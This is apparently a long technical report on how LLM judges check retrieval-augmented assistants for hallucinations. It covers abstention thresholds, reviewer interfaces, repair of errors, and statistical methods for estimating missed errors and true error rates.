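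The last column matters because the researchers chose the best of a huge number of threshold pairs. Each pair's bound is valid on its own, but when many pairs are tried, one is likely to pass by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. The strict correction accounts for every pair tried, which is more cautious than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. The share that can be guaranteed therefore lies between the last two columns, and for Natural Questions that range is too wide to plan with. In the tests, the average error rate stayed within the limit without the correction.

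Some of the gain did not come from the search results. On HotpotQA, the judge could handle 57% of the answers when it received the second-stage prompt with the search results left blank, so the changed prompt alone evidently altered its confidence a great deal. The paper's discussion says that no version without evidence exceeded 7%, but its published results contradict this. Search still improved the verdicts, raising accuracy on Natural Questions from 54% to 79% before any abstention. It also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

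A 20% limit is far too loose for many services. At 5%, the same judge could handle 12% of the TriviaQA answers and almost none of the answers from the other datasets. A better confidence measure would help. With an add-on trained to predict the judge's mistakes, the share of HotpotQA answers the judge could handle at a 10% limit rose from 4% to 44%.

The study describes abstentions as cases for human review, but the researchers did not have people review them and left them out of the results. A language model also decided which answers were correct, by comparing them with reference answers. The experiment therefore shows that searching can reduce the number of cases sent to people, but not how accurate the combined system would be after people reviewed the remaining cases.

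### A separate limit for wrong answers

All three guarantees limit how often the judge's accepted verdicts are mistaken, without distinguishing between missed errors and false flags. This makes them poorly suited to a service with few errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that passes every answer catches no errors but still meets a 10% limit on disagreement without abstaining.

An organisation that wants to catch errors should therefore limit the share of wrong answers that get through, and apply the exact bound to the wrong answers alone. It starts by sending every answer in the calibration set to review. It then gradually raises a threshold, letting answers through unreviewed if their estimated chance of error is no higher than the threshold, and counts the wrong answers that get through. Suppose the set contains 100 wrong answers, and the limit and δ are both 10%. The organisation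 can stop when 5 wrong answers have got through, because a sixth would push the upper bound above 10%. With 5, the bound is about 9%, so recall is probably at least 91%.

If the judge abstains on a wrong answer, that counts as a catch, because the answer goes to a person either way. The chosen recall also affects what share of correct answers goes to review, which the organisation can measure on the calibration set. If that share is too high, the organisation needs a better judge or a looser limit.

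Finding enough wrong answers takes the most work. If 5% of answers are wrong, people have to label about 2,000 random answers to collect 100 errors. Answers the judge flagged in the past can't replace this random sample, because they exclude the errors it missed.

A judge can also stay within an overall limit while missing many errors of a dangerous kind. It might catch nearly all wrong opening hours but miss half of the wrong tax deadlines. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical items, such as amounts and account numbers, each with its own upper bound, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for missed errors in these items. Each extra limit needs its own labelled errors, so it makes sense to reserve separate limits for the few kinds of mistake that do the most harm.

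### When the traffic changes

These guarantees assume that future answers resemble the calibration set. A new tax year, a new product or a new answering model can break that assumption even if the judge stays the same.

When 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge from *RAGTruth* missed 7, so about 0.9% of the answers it passed were wrong. When 182 were wrong, it missed 26, and the share rose to 3.9%. A service that had promised to keep this share below 2% would break its promise even though the judge's recall and false-flag rate had stayed the same. A limit on the share of wrong answers that the judge misses is safer in this respect, because that share does not depend on how common errors are. The service can still exceed this limit if the new errors are harder for the judge to detect.

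Published tests of changing conditions have had encouraging results, but the changes were mild. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from another. The limit held in more than 90% of runs at every level tested, but with a 90% target the judges could handle only 32% of the cases. In the study of web searches, the researchers repeated the searches for two sets of questions about three months later. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the average error rate stayed within the limit and the share of answers judged changed by at most 6 percentage points. The questions themselves stayed the same in both tests, whereas they would change when a government introduces a new benefit.

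Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the answering model or the judge. For gradual changes, a sudden rise or fall in the share of flags or abstentions is a useful warning. But if the judge rates the new errors as correct, the share of flags may not change, and only a fresh sample of labelled answers will reveal the problem.

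## What reviewers do with flags and how corrections are applied

A reviewer of a flagged answer has to decide whether the flag is right and, if it is, what to fix. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited 606 flags and found that 284 (47%) marked real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were mistakes by the checking model. The other 87 involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

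Of the confirmed errors, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds and 24% were misstatements of the strength or logic of a recommendation. A reviewer can settle many such cases by comparing one sentence of the answer with one sentence of the guideline, if both are on the screen.

### What the reviewer needs on screen

The reviewer needs the user's question, the full answer, the disputed claim and the passages that the answering model received. The reviewer also needs earlier messages, because nobody can check an answer to "Can I cancel it?" without knowing what "it" refers to. The judge can mark the disputed claim, but this helps only if the judge is selective. Kumar and colleagues found that judges without the source flagged most of the text even in error-free answers.

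Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *RAGAPHENE A RAG Annotation Platform with Human ENhancements and Edits*, describe an IBM tool for correcting both a RAG system's answers and the passages it retrieved. They asked 31 professional annotators how much the quality of their work would suffer without each feature, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Editing the answer scored 4.26, and highlighting the text that the answer shares with the passages scored 4.13. Marking passages as relevant or irrelevant scored 3.26, and one annotator thought it unnecessary for the task. But engineers need those marks to fix the search, so an organisation may have to require annotators to make them.

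Highlighting the text an answer shares with the guidance can make errors hard to spot. If the answer copies a sentence but changes the fee, nearly the whole sentence is highlighted as a match.

### Whether the judge's verdict helps

People do not always work best with the screen they prefer. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. They saw a RAG system's answer, often with planted errors, and could open the documents. With the plain answer, they got 78.1% of the questions right. Highlighting suspect sentences raised this to 84.4%, and using different colours for contradictions and unsupported claims raised it to 87.5%, although the gain from adding colours may be due to chance.

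Adding written explanations brought no further gain (86.9%), but participants tended to rank screens with more information as more useful. They opened the documents less often when they had explanations (about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12), though the evidence for that difference is weak.

These highlights were unusually reliable, because GPT-5 had labelled 96.5% of the sentences correctly. In a final round, the researchers reversed the labels on half the answers. Participants scored 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the others. The two halves had different questions, so the false labels may not explain the whole gap.

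A larger experiment at Google DeepMind separated the effect of the evidence from that of the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Some workers also saw output from an AI fact-checker that had searched the web. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was right about only 60.5% of them. These sentences resemble the cases on which a judge would abstain.

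| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Its reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve. More accurate verdicts would help more on average, but one reason to have a reviewer is to catch the judge's mistakes.

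Sending the 280 uncertain sentences to people also raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences in the test. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unassisted people judged the uncertain sentences instead, and to 91.3% when those people had the search results and quotations. Both of these higher figures use majority votes. With the evidence, individual workers were right about 75% of the uncertain sentences, while the majority was right about 84.5%, so an organisation with one reviewer per flag should expect a smaller gain.

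The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing workers the evidence no longer measurably improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. An organisation should therefore repeat such a test once its reviewers are experienced.

Reviewers still need something to direct their attention. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Highlighting a claim beside the relevant quotation shows reviewers where to start without stating a conclusion.

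### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Wrong advice can sway even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms that came with an AI's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

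One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision first. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures of this kind reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

People may also change a correct decision after they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected 29 mistakes but made 38 correct judgements wrong. The study reports those 38 as about 7% of all 560 assessments, which understates the danger of wrong advice because the AI was right in some of them.

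It is less clear how much time annotators save by seeing a model's labels first. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label texts without them. But in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Their preregistered experiment, with 410 annotators, is stronger evidence, although both studies concern subjective labels.

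Schroeder and colleagues also found that annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the mix of labels changed. Models then scored higher when measured against those labels, so reviewers who have seen a judge's verdicts should not supply the labels for testing that judge.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see the model's output only after making their first judgement. This keeps their first label independent and still lets them learn from the model, which found some examples they had overlooked. Hiding the verdict achieves little if reviewers know that every answer in their queue was flagged, but mixing in some unflagged answers solves that problem. If the software records reviewers' decisions before and after they see the verdict, the organisation can count how often the verdict corrected them and how often it misled them.

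### From a confirmed error to its repair

The organisation first corrects the reply and, if it can reach the user, sends them the correction. To prevent the next wrong answer, it has to find the cause. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how engineers at Dropbox do this for Dash, an assistant that searches a company's files. They check whether the search retrieved the document, whether the model ignored or never received part of it, and whether the judge scored the answer wrongly.

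| What the reviewer or engineer finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The search missed the right page | Change the search, or the way software splits pages into chunks |
| The page is wrong, outdated or unclear | Edit the page |
| No page covers the question | Write one, or have the assistant decline |
| The model received the right passage but misused it | Change the prompt, or add a training example |
| The model's input was too long and lost its beginning | Raise the limit or shorten the input |
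| The answer was right and the judge was wrong | Change the judge's prompt and add the case to its tests |

It is easy to blame the model for a fault elsewhere. In *RAGAL*, a Romanian government agency's support assistant, the software was silently cutting off the instructions and the highest-ranked documents because nobody had set a maximum input length. The team thought that the small model was ignoring instructions.

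A repair can damage previously correct answers. At Dropbox, changing a single word in a prompt could sharply reduce citation accuracy. The company therefore tests every proposed change on about 150 fixed questions and blocks it if scores fall too far. It also draws new tests from answers that score poorly in live use. Engineers also review 5% to 10% of the test set by hand for each release, because the judge that scores the tests can be wrong.

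Changes to documents need similar checks. *RAGAL* describes software that masked personal names in old support tickets. The software mistook two common Romanian words for usernames and removed them throughout the collection. About 3,000 chunks stayed damaged for eleven days, until someone noticed the fault in a retrieved chunk.

### Support agents who label evidence

The people who take over failed conversations can record the cause while they help the customer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a financial platform. The system's rules and the state of the conversation determine when a person takes over, so these cases do not depend on a judge's flag.

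The support agent sees the customer's question, the necessary conversation history, the assistant's attempted reply and up to 50 help articles the search found. The screen also shows any business rules the system applied. The agent marks the article that would have solved the problem, and the system uses that choice to direct the repair.

If the right article was present but ranked too low, it becomes a training example for the ranking model, along with seven wrong articles. If a rule was misleading, the case goes to the people who maintain the rules. If the evidence was right but the assistant chose badly, the agent's choice and the assistant's form a pair for later training. If no article fits, the team improves the search or writes a new article. Each change must pass a test on past conversations before it goes live.

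This method produces labels at little extra cost, but only for conversations that reach an agent, so it misses cases where a customer accepts a wrong answer and leaves.

After launch, reviewers rated 89.5% of conversations with the new system as correct, compared with 79.0% for the older RAG system. They reviewed 1,508 conversations with each. The company did not assign customers to the two systems at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions each received. The comparison also covers the whole redesign, and the agents' labels are only one part of it.

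### Training on flagged and corrected cases

An organisation may want to retrain a fine-tuned system on the answers that reviewers have corrected. If it uses no other data, the system learns only from errors that the judge can detect. Suppose the system gives 100 wrong answers in a month and the judge flags 70 of them. After retraining, the monthly errors that the judge flags fall from 70 to 20, but those it misses fall only from 30 to 25. Correct flags have fallen by 71% and total errors by only 55%, so the same judge's recall has dropped from 70% to 44% (20 of 45).

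A training set of only failures can also push the model too far in one direction. Wu and colleagues avoided this when they trained their assistant with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. They used 117 pairs from replayed past conversations. In 53 pairs, the assistant should have asked a question instead of giving the wrong article. In 26, it had asked needlessly and should have answered. The other 38 replaced one article with a better one. If they had used only the first kind of pair, the assistant might have learned to ask questions all the time.

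The training raised the number of fully correct conversations in a held-out test set from 173 to 181 out of 200. The researchers do not claim that the gain is statistically significant.

Training a search model on one kind of text can also make it worse at finding others. The *RAGAL* team trained its model on support tickets alone. The right ticket then appeared in the top ten results for 85.0% of test questions, up from 66.3%, but the right official document appeared for 84.9%, down from 88.1%. The team noticed the drop only after it built a separate test for documents. Retraining on both kinds of text restored the document score to 88.1% and kept the gain on tickets.

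That experiment used a search model, but models that answer questions can also lose accuracy on facts they knew before fine-tuning. A safer training set would combine corrected errors with flagged answers that reviewers found correct, ordinary correct answers from across the service, and errors found in random checks. The model will also learn any mistakes the reviewers make. Wu and colleagues removed 14 of 506 groups of ranking examples because their labels looked unreliable.

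### DoorDash's two 90% reductions

DoorDash's support chatbot for delivery drivers combines blocking, monitoring and human support. As Jia and colleagues described it in 2024, the chatbot retrieves help articles and drafts a reply. Software first measures how similar the reply is to parts of those articles and sends it to the driver if the similarity is high enough. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the reply is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and follows company policy. If the reply fails, the system can try again or pass the driver to a human agent.

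A separate judge assesses conversations afterwards. DoorDash staff first read thousands of transcripts and identified five areas to monitor, including retrieval and accuracy. The judge answers open-ended questions about each area, and the team turns frequent problems into fixed checks. People also review a random sample of transcripts. The findings have led DoorDash to remove misleading wording from its help articles.

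The company reports that the blocking check reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. Its post does not include before-and-after error rates, the sample size or who counted the errors, so outsiders cannot verify either figure.

The design also makes a 90% reduction demanding. The system blocks a hallucination only if the similarity check stops it and the language model then rejects it:

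share blocked = share stopped by the first check × share of those rejected by the second

If both checks were equally good, each would have to catch about 95% to block 90% overall. The first check could easily miss a reply that copies an article but changes one number. Repeated attempts could also introduce new errors. The 90% figure could still be right if most hallucinations in this service differed greatly from the text of the articles.

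A later DoorDash post, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026), reports another 90% reduction, but with a different cause. The team found that raw records of events and tool results were confusing the chatbot, and replaced them with a structured summary of the case. Simulated customers then tested dozens of versions, and a judge checked each conversation for hallucinations.

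The team had adjusted this judge until its precision and recall against human labels passed a set threshold, but the post does not include the results. The team wrote that the 90% reduction "carried over into production", again without giving error rates. The test scenarios came from known failures, and the developers used the judge's pass rate as their target, so the simulation may exaggerate the improvement. The two reductions have different starting points, so multiplying them to claim a 99% reduction would be wrong.

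### RAGAL's judge and the people who audited it

The *RAGAL* team could not send its data to an outside provider, so it ran a very large open model on its own hardware. Each verdict took about nine minutes. The team had to restart with corrected instructions because of the false 60% hallucination rate. People then audited the first 21 new verdicts and judged about 76% of them sound. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

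The corrected instructions had faults too. The field for reporting gaps in the documents was always true, so it could not show where documents were missing. The judge was also unreliable at the extremes of its scale. It found complete disagreement with the real solution on five tickets, and people overturned three of those verdicts. Because of mistakes like these, the team requires a person to confirm a verdict before anyone edits a document.

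The overall pattern of 151 verdicts was more useful. The most common substantive flaw the judge flagged was that answers lacked the database scripts needed to fix a problem. The team investigated and found that splitting tickets into chunks had separated the script from the problem description in 73% of the 1,362 tickets with scripts, so a search could find the description without the script.

The team changed the system so that it supplies the whole ticket whenever the search finds part of one. On 27 tickets with scripts, the share of key database names that appeared in the answers rose from 46% to 83%. The judge's average grade fell from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, a change that may be due to chance. The judge had helped the team find the fault, but the team had to count the missing names directly to confirm the repair.

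### Automatic repair

Software can also repair flagged answers without a person. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to repair 916 *RAGTruth* answers that a detector had flagged: deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. A language model first checked each claim against the source. When a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler method, ending with deletion.

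In one example, an answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the other two methods kept the part about prison. But replacement went badly wrong in another answer, where it swapped a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere for a complaint about the menu.

Three judges then decided whether each answer still contained an error.

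| Method | Answers with an error, Qwen 2.5 | Answers with an error, Llama 3.1 | Answers with an error, Gemma 2 | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Deletion | 54% | 65% | 95% | 64% |
| Replacement with source text | 62% | 69% | 96% | 75% |
| Rewriting | 65% | 71% | 98% | 80% |

All three judges ranked deletion first, but this partly reflects the measure, since an empty answer contains no errors. Nobody tested whether the repaired answers were still useful. For example, deleting one of the conditions for receiving a benefit could mislead a reader who assumes the remaining list is complete.

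The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The judges' verdicts on the original answers agreed poorly with the human labels (kappas from 0.03 to 0.32). Gemma found errors in almost everything, which left little room for any method to improve its score.

Human annotators found no error in 176 of the 916 answers, but the system edited 147 of those 176. Its claim checker found 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to the human labels. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the study cannot show how many.

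A reviewer could use these methods to draft corrections, compare each draft with the original claim and the source, and reject edits to answers that were already sound. Without this review, false flags lead directly to changes, as happened when an answering model revised its work based on reports from a judge that could not see the source.

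## Estimating missed errors and the true error rate

Reviewers who see only flagged answers can measure a judge's precision but not its recall. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers and reviewers confirm that 600 of the flagged answers are wrong, so its precision is 60%. Its recall would be 97% if it missed 20 other errors and 23% if it missed 2,000, but the reviewers would see the same 600 errors in either case.

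Judges in live services can have very low recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that the judge built into a production agent for handling transactions caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. It caught faults visible in a single reply, such as invented statistics, but missed those that depended on the rest of the conversation, such as what was in the customer's cart.

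### Checking a random sample of unflagged answers

To estimate recall, people have to check some of the answers that the judge passed. Suppose they check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers at random and find 6 wrong. That is 2%, which implies about 180 missed errors among the 9,000. Then

recall = 600 / (600 + 180) = 77%

and the error rate of the whole service is 780 in 10,000, or 7.8%.

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The binomial distribution gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.3% for the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. The judge may therefore have missed as few as 66 errors or as many as 387, and its recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 90%. If people checked 1,200 unflagged answers and found 24 wrong, the range for recall would narrow to about 69% to 84%. Even if they found no errors in 300 answers, the judge could have missed up to about 90.

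A second person should confirm each error in the sample. If reviewers mark just 1% of correct answers as wrong, about three of the six errors would actually be correct answers.

Reviewing the flagged answers and the sample takes 1,300 reviews in total. A random sample of 1,300 from all 10,000 answers would estimate the error rate about as precisely, but reviewers would find only about 100 errors to correct instead of 606.

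The organisation can sample some groups of answers more heavily than others, provided that it knows each answer's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends audits of this kind. If people check 10% of the unflagged answers about tax and 1% of the rest, each tax error they find stands for 10 missed errors and each other error stands for 100. Sampling more heavily where errors matter most finds more of those errors, but a single error found in the thinly sampled group adds 100 to the estimated total.

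In a convenience sample, each answer's chance of being selected is unknown. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes such samples as a common way to validate judges and notes that researchers seldom justify the sample size. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) suggests sending the riskiest answers to reviewers and separately measuring errors among the released answers.

### From the flagged share to the error rate

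A dashboard may show only the share of answers that the judge flags. That share is not the error rate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed errors:

flagged share = recall × error rate + false-flag rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

If a judge with a recall of 70% and a false-flag rate of 10% flags 20% of answers, the true error rate is (20 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 16.7%. Among 10,000 answers, 1,667 are wrong and the judge flags 1,167 of them, along with 833 of the 8,333 correct ones.

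For this judge, the flagged share matches the error rate only when 25% of answers are wrong. It is too high when fewer answers are wrong and too low when more are. The flagged share also understates improvement. If the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, the flagged share falls only from 16% to 13%.

In *The RAT*, GPT-4o mini flagged 43% to 48% of the answers that three small models gave to HotpotQA questions, although about 67% to 70% were wrong. For one of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, it flagged 48% of answers, with a recall of 68% and a false-flag rate of 6%. From these figures, the formula gives an error rate of 68%, against a measured 67%. The match only confirms the arithmetic, because the recall and false-flag rate came from answers to questions in the same collection. The measured error rate is probably too high, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

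The formula works badly when recall is close to the false-flag rate. For the judge with a recall of 70%, an error of 1 percentage point in the measured false-flag rate shifts the estimated error rate by about 1.4 points. If recall were 20%, the shift would be about 8 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge can have this problem even if its accuracy is high.

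### How certain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They count a correct answer as the positive case, so their "specificity" is what this report calls recall, and their "sensitivity" is 1 minus the false-flag rate.

Let f be the flagged share among n judged answers and e the corrected error rate. Let r be the recall, measured on w wrong answers that people have labelled, and a the false-flag rate, measured on c correct ones. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin of error is

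1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n + e² × r(1 − r)/w + (1 − e)² × a(1 − a)/c] / (r − a)

With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the interval around 16.7% runs from about 6% to 24%. Judging more answers would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Most of that uncertainty concerns the false-flag rate, which applies to the five answers in six that are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the labels unevenly:

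w / c ≈ f / (1 − f) × √[(1 − r) / a]

Here the rule gives about 60 wrong and 140 correct answers, and the interval shrinks from 18 points wide to 16. The organisation can start with about 10 answers of each kind to get rough values for r and a. As with review thresholds, it cannot take the wrong answers from those the judge has already flagged.

Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would do better still. The interval would then be only about 10 points wide. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers and a large calibration set that reflects the normal mix of wrong and correct answers. The condition is

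e(1 − e) > [e × r(1 − r) + (1 − e) × a(1 − a)] / (r − a)²

If a judge has 90% recall and a 10% false-flag rate, correcting the estimated error rate for the judge's mistakes is worth the labels it requires only when more than about 17% of answers are wrong. With 95% recall and a 5% false-flag rate, the threshold falls to about 6%. Many services have few errors and a judge weaker than the second one, so the correction wastes labels unless they can reuse the calibration set.

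In tests on human preferences between chatbot replies, none of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set. With few labels, correction can make results worse. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six chatbots correctly in 86% of trials. After a correction based on a tenth of the data, that fell to 46%. When the calibration set was four times as large, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%.

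### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels when they come from a random sample of current answers. It starts from the flagged share and uses the human labels to measure how far that share is from the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a simple version, which for error rates becomes

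error rate = flagged share of all answers + (error rate in the sample − flagged share in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of all answers. In a random sample of 300 answers, people find 50 wrong (16.7%) and the judge flags 63 (21%). The estimated true error rate is 20% + 16.7% − 21% = 15.7%.

This version trusts the judge fully and can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A tuned version gives the judge a weight, λ:

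error rate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all answers − flagged share in the sample)

With the judge from the previous example, the best λ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 16.2%. The sample contained slightly more flagged answers than usual, so it probably contained slightly more wrong ones too, and the method lowers the estimate to correct for this. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

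The table compares the methods for an error rate of 16.7%, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judged answers.

| Method | Margin of error | Can it use old labels after the error rate changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 points | No |
| Correction formula | ±8.0 points | Yes, if recall and the false-flag rate are unchanged |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points | No |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that no standard method is more precise than the tuned version for yes-or-no verdicts and large random samples. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons, using human choices for a tenth of the data. The correction formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so wide that they gave almost no information, while the tuned version's were 27 to 30 points wide.

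That threefold improvement is over the correction formula, not over human labels alone. Each experiment used about 41 to 49 labels, which by the usual formula would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points without a judge. The judges in this test were weak and apparently saved no labelling. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that correction methods became unstable below about 200 expert labels. It estimated relationships between variables rather than a single rate, so 200 is only a rough guide here.

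### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any unbiased method can gain from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts when people label a random sample. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. With f, e, r and a as before,

ρ² = e(1 − e)(r − a)² / [f(1 − f)]

and each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, however many answers the judge reads.

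The table applies this to three judges that Liu and colleagues tested on *RAGTruth*, assuming that 10% of answers are wrong.

| Judge | Recall | False-flag rate | What 300 human labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 530 |
| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 390 |
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 360 |

The judge that finds the fewest errors is the most useful for estimating how many there are, because it raises fewer false flags and false flags make the count less reliable. An organisation might therefore use one judge to catch errors and another to track the error rate.

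If a judge's verdicts are correct less often than the model's answers, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed to estimate the error rate. This condition is easily met when a service makes few errors. For example, if 90% of answers are correct, a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones is right only 88% of the time. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the yes-or-no verdicts of 2024 models reduced the labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

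The limit of two does not hold when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. This may be true of a grounding check, because the judge only has to compare the answer with its passages. High agreement alone does not guarantee a saving, since the hypothetical judge with 90% agreement but a kappa near 0 would save almost nothing.

The gains in *The RAT* were small too. Adding 5,000 judged answers to 200 human-labelled ones narrowed the interval for one system's success rate from 12.5 points to 11.5. Dorner's formula predicts nearly the same gain from that judge's recall of 57% and false-flag rate of 12%. Adding 50 more human labels instead would have narrowed the interval by a similar amount, and another 5,000 judged answers would have narrowed it hardly any further.

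Choosing which answers people label can also save work. *Metric Match* (Unell and Boneh, 2026) uses model-written labels to pick a small set of answers meant to represent the whole. Across 15 datasets, this cut the number of human labels needed by 32.5% compared with random selection. But the goal was to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's, not how many errors the judge misses. If the model labels the same wrong answers correct as the judge does, the chosen set may contain too few of them, so a random sample is safer for measuring recall.

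### Reusing old labels when conditions change

The correction formula's main advantage is that it can track a changing error rate without new labels. Lee and colleagues assume only that recall and the false-flag rate stay the same. If the flagged share rises from 20% to 26% the next month, the formula gives (26 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 26.7%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the same 3.3 points as before and give 22.7%, which is too low. In simulations where the error rate differed between the calibration set and the new answers, the correction formula was the only method that stayed accurate.

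However, a judge's recall and false-flag rate can change with the answers being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges mark answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the gap between Mistral Large's recall and its false-flag rate was 38 points for Qwen's answers but only 9 for Gemma's.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | 95% interval |
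|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration set made a wrong conclusion worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. An organisation that replaced Qwen with Gemma and kept its old calibration set could have concluded that Gemma, the better model, was much worse. Separate labels correctly showed which model was better but overstated its lead.

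Comparing the judge's error rates on the two models can help detect this problem but may miss it. In mathematics, the rates showed no clear difference and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends that every report of a corrected rate include the judge's recall and false-flag rate, the uncertainty in both, and whether the calibration answers came from the model under test.

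Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. This handles a change in the mix of answers, but it requires labels for each group and would not help with a new kind of error that none of the groups contains.

### Keeping the estimates up to date

A fixed set of labelled answers shows whether the judge itself has changed. If the team runs the judge on these answers every week with the same sources, a shift beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the model, its prompt or the software around it. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) warns that verdicts from the Anthropic and Google judges it tested could drift without notice because the models had no dated version names. The production judge it examined, GPT-4o mini, had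 a kappa of only 0.04 with human labels, and the researchers call for periodic calibration against labels from the organisation's own field.

Fixed cases cannot reveal new kinds of error, and a team that keeps adjusting its judge to pass them will overestimate its recall. Fresh random samples of current answers can reveal new kinds of error, but small samples detect only large changes in the error rate. If 2% of unflagged answers are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 300 will contain about 6 errors. An alarm set at 12 errors would seldom go off by chance, but it would miss a doubling of the error rate almost half the time. Pooling four weeks of samples and setting the alarm at 35 would detect the doubling about 97% of the time.

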